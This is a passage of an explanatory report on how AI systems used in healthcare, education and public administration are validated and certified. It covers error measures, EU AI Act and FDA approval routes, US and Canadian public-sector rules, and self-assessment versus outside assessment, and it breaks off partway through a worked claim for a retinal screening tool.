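# Certifying and Validating AI Systems in Healthcare, Education and Public Administration: What Reliability Assessment Can and Cannot Establish

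## What certifying, validating and calling a system reliable mean

Hospitals, examination bodies and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who needs treatment, what mark an essay deserves and which benefit claims to investigate. Before anyone relies on such a system, someone has to show that it is fit for the job, and often someone else has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Both tasks draw on engineering, medical statistics and the theory of educational testing. These fields give different meanings to some of the same words, especially "reliable" and "valid".

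Suppose a hospital is considering buying a system to screen patients for an eye disease, and the vendor reports that it is 90% accurate. The hospital cannot tell from that figure how many of the errors are missed patients and how many are false alarms. It also does not know who decided the correct answers, how many patients the vendor tested, whether those patients resembled its own, whether the vendor tested the version it is selling, or what its doctors will do with the output.

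Gaps like these have led to legal action. Workado, a US company, advertised a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is about chance level. According to the complaint, the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing. A detector may do well on term papers and badly on blog posts, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference. The FTC's final order bars the company from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

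Four large Texas hospitals gave patient data to Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment plans. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of under 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The state's attorney general called the metrics "likely inaccurate"; Pieces stands by them and denies wrongdoing, Healthcare Dive reported. To interpret this rate, a buyer would need to know what counts as severe, whether the rate is per summary or per sentence, and how many outputs the company checked.

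### Error measures in 1,000 cases

Suppose the eye-screening vendor tested its system on 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease according to the reference standard. The reference standard is the judgement or measurement that testers treat as the correct answer, which here might be the judgement of a panel of eye specialists. The numbers are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
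|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System does not flag the person | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is 90 + 810 out of 1,000, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is only 90 of 180, or 50%, so half of the people the hospital calls back don't have the disease.

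A system that never flagged anyone would also be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 900 healthy people, but its sensitivity would be zero. If the original system is moved from a specialist clinic to the general public, where perhaps 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, it finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 others. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its positive predictive value drops to about 8%.

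Most systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, reduces the curve to one number. If every true case is paired with every non-case, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true case gets the higher score, with ties counting half. The test above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the system ranked the equivalent of 85,500 correctly. Random scoring gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so the hospital cannot use it to work out how many patients the system will miss or call back.

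*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, advises pairing any accuracy figure with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. The document is part of a voluntary framework that NIST is now revising.

### Certification, verification and validation

Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking whether a system meets legal or technical requirements. The provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) or an outside body may do the checking. Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that the system, or the organisation that makes it, meets stated requirements. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines certification more narrowly, as a statement by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using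 the product. It calls a provider's own statement a "declaration". A hospital that sees "certified" in a brochure should therefore ask who issued the certificate.

Under the same standard, a requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so a certificate can cover only what has been stated. If nobody wrote down a requirement about patients with cataracts, a system can pass every check and still fail those patients. The standard also notes that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

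Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, while validation checks that it does what its intended use requires. The intended use is the stated task, population, setting and user. Verification of the eye-screening system might confirm that it rejects blurred photographs, applies the right threshold and returns a result within a minute. The system could pass these checks and still miss disease in this hospital's patients, which only validation would reveal. External validation, the strongest form, tests the finished system on data from places or periods that its developers did not use.

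Standards bodies do not agree on what "validation" and "verification" mean, so two assessors can use the same words for different checks. NIST's definition of validation is close to the one above, whereas ISO/IEC apply "validation" to claims about an intended future use and "verification" to claims about things that have already happened.

In testing theory, validity also includes construct validity, the degree to which an output measures what people say it measures. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job. An employer reads a low prediction as a lack of diligence and turns the applicant down. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not show whether the applicant is diligent, because people also leave jobs because of poor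 conditions or better offers. More records of the same kind would not help, since both explanations fit them equally well.

Under the US *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted in Shepard (2016), validity requires evidence and theory to support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, "a valid test" is shorthand, and a score that is valid for placing students in classes may not be valid for ranking their schools. AERA and NCME, two of the bodies responsible for the *Standards*, have been consulting their members on a revision of the 2014 edition.

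Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions depart from the normal ones, as when a photograph is badly lit. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and those it processes in use. A new camera or a change in who comes to the clinic can cause it. Transparency means giving the people who assess, use or are affected by a system the information they need about it, through documents, explanations or access. It can't replace the other properties, because a hospital could read all of a system's code and still not know whether the output is right about its patients.

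### Three senses of "reliable"

Engineers call a part reliable when it rarely fails. NIST, following international standards, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability claim in this sense is incomplete unless it specifies the period, the conditions and what counts as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a very demanding example from aviation, a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

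In testing theory, a test is reliable to the extent that the same students would get much the same marks if they sat an equivalent paper or if other examiners marked their scripts. Formally, reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance, where a student's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If a set of marks has a variance of 16, of which 12 comes from real differences between students and 4 from noise, the reliability is 12/16, or 0.75.

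An assessment can have a high reliability value and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a program that marked essays only by length would give the same essay the same mark every time without assessing its quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, states that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

People who work with a system every day tend to use "reliable" in another sense, to mean that its performance is steady in use. Two AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) could each have a 90% success rate over the same ten tasks. One always completes the same nine tasks and fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency by taking each task's success rate p, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks.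 The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. Staff can learn not to give the first agent the tenth task, but they have to check everything the second agent does.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into the tools. Accuracy rose substantially across those two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many still performed worse when instructions were reworded. Neither task set comes from a hospital, an exam board or a benefits office, so the scores do not carry over to those settings, though the finding that accuracy can improve without a similar improvement in reliability probably does.

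As a working definition, reliability is how consistently a system performs as required under stated conditions. This is broad enough to cover healthcare, education and public administration. Two narrower quantities, also called reliability, are better named "failure rate" and "agreement between scores".

### Why learned systems are harder to certify than ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples, usually because nobody could write the rules down. No one has a complete list of the pixel patterns that indicate a diseased retina, for example. There is therefore no full specification to verify the system against, and *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) attributes the prevalence of bugs in such systems to this lack. Engineers have to gather the requirements that do exist from scattered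 sources. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which is about machines with learned components, lists regulations, safety cases, incident reports and unspoken expectations among these sources.

Developers can still specify and verify parts of a system, such as the inputs it accepts or the actions it must never take. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that all such verification rests on strong assumptions, and that parts can interact badly even when each meets its specification.

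Assessors also have to infer a system's behaviour from samples. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) uses the simple task of deciding which of two m-bit whole numbers is larger. To be certain that a neural network has learned it exactly, one might have to try all 2^(2m) inputs. For ordinary 32-bit numbers that is about 18 billion billion pairs, or nearly 600 years of testing at a billion pairs a second. If the comparison is written by hand, a programmer can read the one line of code that performs it. A retinal photograph has vastly more possible values than a pair of numbers, so any feasible test covers only a sample of them, and its result has a margin of error. Developers often leave that margin out. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

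Like AI systems, conventional products ship with faults that testing missed. *Unsafe at any AUC* mentions two well-known bugs in Intel processors that complete testing would have revealed. The difference is that an engineer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually identify the rule that caused it and correct it.

Finally, the setting changes. A system trained on data from one hospital's patients depends on later patients being similar. Using a system can also alter the data, for instance when an agency's choice of whom to inspect determines which records it collects. Testing methods are still developing too. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline for a future standard, leaves specific methods to an appendix, partly because some of them are immature.

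### How medicine, education and public administration differ

In medicine, diagnoses can often be checked, and for many products a regulator reviews the evidence before sale. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, is a favourable case because it has a clinical definition and visible signs. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a system reached high sensitivity and specificity against the judgement of ophthalmologists. They consider this good evidence that the system can detect the disease in photographs, but not enough to justify letting it guide referrals at a particular clinic. Even here the reference standard is imperfect, because specialists disagree about some images.

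Educational assessment tries to measure things like a student's grasp of history, which nobody can observe directly. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) explains that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks. Exam boards can treat the principal examiner's mark as definitive, but comparing other marks with it measures agreement with that examiner rather than accuracy. Exam boards in England also rarely pretest or reuse questions, so an automated marker would face new ones at every sitting. Ofqual's rules do not currently allow AI to be the sole marker.

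Public agencies often learn the truth only about the people they investigate. Suppose that the 1,000 cases in the table are benefit claims and that caseworkers investigate only the 180 that the system flagged. They find 90 improper claims and 90 proper ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 50%, but they know nothing about the other 820. The system's sensitivity is 90% if 10 of those are improper and 23% if 300 are, and the agency's records look the same in both cases. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where employers see how well people perform only if they hire them. The agency has to investigate some unflagged claims too, preferably chosen at random, because flagged cases alone cannot show how many improper claims the system missed.

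### The order of the work

The first step is to identify the approval route, because the applicable law determines who must check the system and against which requirements. The provider then writes down the claim: what the system does, for whom, where, who uses it and how well it performs. This should happen before testing, because a provider who writes the claim afterwards can tailor it to the results. The number and kinds of test cases and the reference standard must fit the claim, and the tests should include altered and unusual inputs.

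Even a system that tests well needs a trial in a hospital or a pilot in an agency to show what happens when people use it. Here too, the result applies to the whole arrangement. Mukundan and colleagues argue that if patients do better when doctors use an AI diagnosis tool, the trial supports that combination of model, doctors and workflow, but does not show that the model would do as well alone. Documentation records the version, the evidence and the limits so that a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can compare them with its own circumstances. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. ISO/IEC call the repeated checks behind a certificate "surveillance", and the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it when the system no longer meets the requirements.

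## Which approval route applies and who does the checking

The approval route depends much more on what a system is for and where its provider wants to sell it than on the technology. In the EU, a language model faces strict rules when it marks exam essays but almost none when it helps a student practise French at home. Three systems illustrate the differences: a retinal screening tool that tells a clinic which patients to refer, an essay marker that proposes exam grades, and a risk score that a welfare agency uses to choose which claims to investigate. In both the EU and the US, only the retinal tool normally has to satisfy an outside examiner before sale.

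### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act and moved its deadlines.

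The European Commission's *AI Act* overview uses exam scoring as a standard example of high-risk AI, and the Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains in more detail which educational tools are high-risk. A grading system is high-risk if its marks count towards a final evaluation, which clearly covers the essay marker. A learning assistant that mainly gives feedback is also high-risk if teachers use its reports when they decide end-of-term grades. A pronunciation tool that only the student uses is not on the high-risk list, and neither is software that checks homework for plagiarism.

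Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is listed in Annex III but whose role is minor, such as a program that averages grades teachers have already given, or one that looks for ambiguous wording in a finished exam paper. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Otherwise the provider decides whether the exemption applies, so in borderline cases its own judgement determines whether any further check takes place. The provider must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database, although the European Parliament and Council have shortened that entry.

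The welfare score is harder to classify. Point 5(a) of Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score that settles claims is covered. A score that only selects claims for checking is probably covered too, because it affects who loses a benefit, although an agency might argue that its caseworkers evaluate eligibility, not the score. The agency probably could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the score rates individuals from their personal data. Point 5(a) also lacks the exception for fraud detection found in the neighbouring entry on credit scoring. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a separate part to this use. Until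 a final version settles the question, an agency would be prudent to treat its score as high-risk.

Product law determines the approval route for the retinal tool. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The manufacturer of a device in class IIa or higher needs a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. That requirement also makes the tool high-risk under the AI Act. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. This may help the maker of a scanner with a smart menu, but it doesn't affect the retinal tool, which is itself the medical device.

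### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The requirements are the same for all high-risk systems, whichever way they entered the class. The provider must do the following:

- Article 9 (risk management): identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance.
- Article 10 (data): use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
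- Article 11 (technical documentation): prepare a file showing compliance before sale, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12 (records): build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13 (information for deployers): supply instructions that give the intended purpose, the accuracy to expect and the known limits.
- Article 14 (human oversight): design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, override it and stop it.
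- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): achieve an appropriate level of each and maintain it throughout the system's life.

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and under Article 9 the provider chooses the thresholds. Two essay-marking systems could therefore both comply even if one agreed with senior examiners much more often than the other. To compare them, an exam board needs the declared accuracy figures and details of the test that produced them.

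### The provider's own assessment and the notified body's

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider follows "internal control" for every use in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition, and no notified body takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its design and development process matches that file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system.

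No one outside the company has to read the file before the essay marker goes on sale, but national authorities can demand it later. If the company built the essay marker on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises it instead of the national authorities. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, internal control results in a declaration, not a certificate.

A notified body does considerably more, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It assesses the quality management system and examines the technical file. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues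 a certificate identifying the system and then audits the provider periodically.

Even so, independent testing is a fallback in this procedure. A notified body that finds the provider's study convincing can approve the system without testing it on any new cases. A hospital should therefore not assume that anyone other than the manufacturer measured the error rate in an approved file.

Article 27 generally requires a public agency or state school to assess how an Annex III system will affect fundamental rights before deploying it. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm could follow and what people can do about it. An agency could complete it without measuring how often the system is wrong. An agency that develops its own system also takes on the provider's duties, so the same organisation builds, assesses and uses it.

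The Act allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to education, public benefits and the other Annex III uses. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The dates, and what changed for medical devices

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk through product law. The original general date was 2 August 2026. Sources differ on when legislators adopted the change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the date as 29 May 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial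 intelligence* (2026) confirms the June vote, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, shows publication on 24 July, and the regulation took effect three days later.

A provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An essay-marking system launched in 2026 and sold only to private colleges might never need an assessment if its design doesn't change significantly. A buyer in 2028 should therefore ask when the model first went on sale.

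The amendments changed the timing and procedure for medical devices but kept the AI Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector law takes over almost entirely, but left medical devices where they were. A device maker follows the conformity procedure in medical device law, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of that procedure. Parts of Annex VII also apply, including those on data access, extra tests and audits.

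The amendments also oblige the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because device law gives equal or better protection. Until it does, a manufacturer can't know exactly what its file must contain in 2028. Notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI requirements under their existing designation if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Anyone preparing a file should also check that their copy of the Act includes the amendments. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 carries a notice that it does not yet include them, whereas *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) marks them in colour.

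None of this delays device law. A retinal tool already needs a clinical evaluation and a notified body's certificate under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires the benefits to outweigh the risks for the intended patients. That too is a judgement on the evidence, and the regulation sets no fixed error rate for it.

### Harmonised standards and the first one to appear

Since the Act says so little about methods, much depends on harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider may use other methods, but must show that they are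 good enough.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the first standard, EN 18286:2026, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026. The rest were still unfinished that month. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as out for public consultation, while those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage.

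EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, the subject of Article 17. This includes who is responsible for what, how the company controls design changes and how it keeps records. That scope is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it announces that the standard "changes everything". Articles 9 to 15 are separate requirements, so a company that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its system is accurate or robust.

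Other management standards help even less with legal compliance. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares Article 17 with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Neither standard covers the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in EN 18286, but readers can easily check the gaps it lists against the Act.

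### Why a management certificate is not an error rate

Suppose two companies sell retinal tools, and each holds a certificate for its quality management. The first company's procedures require its tool to find at least 95% of diseased eyes before release, while the second company's require 70%. An auditor finds that each company has tested its tool, recorded the result and followed its own release rule, so both keep their certificates. Out of 100 diseased eyes, the first tool may miss 5 and the second 30. A careful auditor might well question the 70% minimum, but neither company's minimum would appear on its certificate.

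Management certificates still have some value. A measured error rate is useless if the company can't say which version it tested, and a quality system should provide good version control. The certificate makes it more believable that the tests took place as described, but the buyer still needs the results.

The PIP scandal shows how wide the gap can be between an approved quality system and the product sold. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved and regularly audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant maker. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company was filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits or examine the devices themselves, although it had to act if it received evidence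 of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices.

A hospital can usually tell the two kinds of certificate apart because a product certificate identifies a system, its version and its intended purpose, while a management certificate identifies a company, its sites and the activities the auditor covered.

### Medical devices in the United States

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself, using evidence that the manufacturer supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised devices with AI functions, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA has three main pathways for reviewing devices before sale.

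Most of these devices came through 510(k), the FDA's pathway for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance. Any differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

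A 510(k) clearance rests on a comparison with the predicate, so it doesn't show that a new device improves patients' health if the predicate was never shown to do so. Small losses in sensitivity can also add up over successive clearances. A tool with 86% sensitivity might pass as equivalent to one with 87%, then serve as the predicate for another with 85%. The FDA can prevent this by setting performance requirements for a whole device type. Because manufacturers often test on different patients, two tools with the same published sensitivity may perform quite differently on the same group.

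De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The FDA decides whether general rules, plus special ones for that device type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for others. Retinal screening entered the US market this way in 2018, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the image. The trial's preset minimums were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Later retinal tools have used 510(k), and a new one with a similar intended use probably would too.

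Premarket approval is the most demanding pathway. It applies to high-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate. Few AI devices have needed it. The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a device through premarket approval, so a vendor that calls a cleared device "FDA approved" overstates what the agency decided. A "breakthrough" designation is not an authorisation. The FDA gave one to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients in March 2026, when it had apparently authorised no generative AI device.

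Much clinical software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software, electronic patient records and wellness apps unrelated to disease. It also excluded some decision support software, which gives a health professional recommendations about a patient. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the retinal tool remains a device. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might qualify if it displays its reasons well enough.

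That exclusion assumes that doctors will check the reasons for the software's suggestions. A busy doctor may not, and the FDA will not have examined how often the suggestions are wrong. The hospital may be the first organisation other than the vendor to look at the evidence. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent guidance on decision support and wellness products as somewhat deregulatory.

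### Public agencies in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It treats an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Decisions about government benefits are among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. Before and during such a use, an agency has to carry out a set of minimum practices:

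- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the expected conditions of use
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer affected people a remedy or appeal
- consult users and the public

The agency does all of this itself. Someone in the agency who had no direct part in developing the system must review the impact assessment, so the reviewer has some distance from the project but is not an outsider. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. If the vendor withholds its code and data, the agency can test the system by submitting cases and observing the outputs, which is often more informative than inspecting the code and data.

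An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system by determining in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, review them every year and publish a summary. Small pilots can also be exempt. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. The memorandum binds only federal agencies. States run much of the US welfare system, including Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so a state agency's risk score may not be subject to a comparable rule unless the state has written one.

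Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Department staff answer questions about the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the safeguards. The answers produce an impact score, which places the system at one of four levels. From level II upwards, the department must obtain a review by a qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also publish their completed assessments.

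A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its impact score. Suppose a benefits system scores 55% of the maximum, which is level III. The deduction lowers its score to 46.75%, which is level II, so the department may automate the final decision. This rewards good practice, but the people answering the questions know the thresholds and could adjust their answers to reach them. The assessment estimates how much harm a system could do if it failed, but the department has to test the system to find out how often it fails.

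### Schools and exam boards

Educational AI has no general pre-sale approval process. In the EU, providers of essay-marking systems will assess their own products, but only once the high-risk rules begin to apply. In the US, no federal agency authorises such products. Federal school funding law defines levels of evidence for some programmes that schools buy with federal money. Randomised trials are at the top, but the law also accepts a reasoned case that a programme should work. England's Department for Education has published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools but does not use them to license products.

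In England, Ofqual regulates the exam boards instead. It bars them from using AI as the sole marker, whatever the results of a vendor's own tests. Elsewhere, buyers often make the real approval decision during procurement. A board can require in the contract that the vendor first mark a sample of the board's own scripts without seeing the examiners' marks. This test is stricter than any that regulators currently impose before sale.

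### Self-assessment or outside assessment

The first argument for self-assessment is that the people who built a system know its weak points, and outside assessors with the right skills are scarce. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it defended internal control partly by arguing that auditing expertise was only starting to accumulate.

Capacity is a more serious problem, and the best evidence comes from medical devices. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the EU's new device rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU had to extend the transition by several years to keep existing products on the market. Sending every essay-marking and welfare-scoring system to the same kind of organisation could create another backlog, and delay is also harmful if those systems are better than current practice.

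The cost of outside review matters less than one might expect, at least for larger companies. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verifying an average high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500. Standard FDA fees in fiscal year 2026 were about $26,000 for a 510(k), $174,000 for a De Novo request and $579,000 for premarket approval. The clinical studies usually cost far more than the fee, and an honest self-assessment would need many of the same studies.

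However, the provider has a conflict of interest. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven retinal algorithms from five companies on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A clinic relying on a company's marketing could have bought a tool that missed about half of the patients it was supposed to find. The veterans may have differed from the companies' own test patients, so the study doesn't prove that any company misreported its results. But only a common outside test could have revealed how much the algorithms' sensitivity differed.

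Providers also have a reason to decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but gives them considerable discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, but outsiders can't tell which. The exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act creates a similar difficulty, though the duty to register should reduce it.

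Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too, particularly when the company they assess chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings repeated. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.

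The size of that effect may not carry over to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than the quality of an essay mark, but the incentive very probably does. Manufacturers in the EU choose and pay their notified body, as the Gujarat plants did their auditors, although authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation. Who selects and pays the assessor, and whether anyone repeats the tests, may therefore matter as much as the assessor's formal independence. For essay markers and welfare scores, a practical compromise is for the buyer to commission a test on cases the provider has never seen. This needs far less capacity than full certification and measures the error rate directly.

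| | Retinal screening tool | Essay marker | Welfare risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal basis | Medical device law, and the AI Act through Annex I | AI Act, Annex III, point 3 | AI Act, Annex III, point 5(a), if it evaluates eligibility |
| Who checks before use in the EU | Notified body | Provider; a public deployer also assesses effects on rights | Provider; the agency also assesses effects on rights |
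| EU threshold | Benefits outweigh risks; "appropriate" accuracy | "Appropriate" accuracy, with thresholds the provider sets | "Appropriate" accuracy, with thresholds the provider sets |
| AI Act requirements apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027; existing systems by 2 August 2030 |
| US route | FDA review: 510(k) if there is a predicate, otherwise usually De Novo | No general approval; the exam body or school decides | M-25-21 for federal agencies; state rules, if any, for state agencies |
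| US threshold | Equivalence to the predicate, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Whatever the buyer's contract requires | Minimum practices, with no set error rate |
| Canadian federal route | Outside the impact assessment unless it automates a federal decision | Outside the impact assessment unless it automates a federal decision | Algorithmic Impact Assessment by the department, with expert review from level II |

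## Writing down the claim that the evidence must support

No test can show that a retinal screening tool "is safe" until somebody specifies which errors count, among which patients, and how many would be too many. A provider can make the claim testable by settling nine points, shown in the table below for an invented tool. Most of the details follow the trial of IDx-DR, the retinal tool that the FDA authorised in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes that trial.

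### A complete claim for a retinal screening tool

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Version 3.2 detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, including swelling of the central retina (macular oedema), in either eye. It does not look for any other disease. |
| Population | Adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision. |
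| Setting | Primary care clinics in the US that use one named camera model. |
| User | Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography, after four hours of training. No specialist looks at the photographs before the result. |
| Reference standard | The majority grade of three trained readers who do not know the tool's result. They use wide-angle stereo photographs and a depth scan of the retina. |
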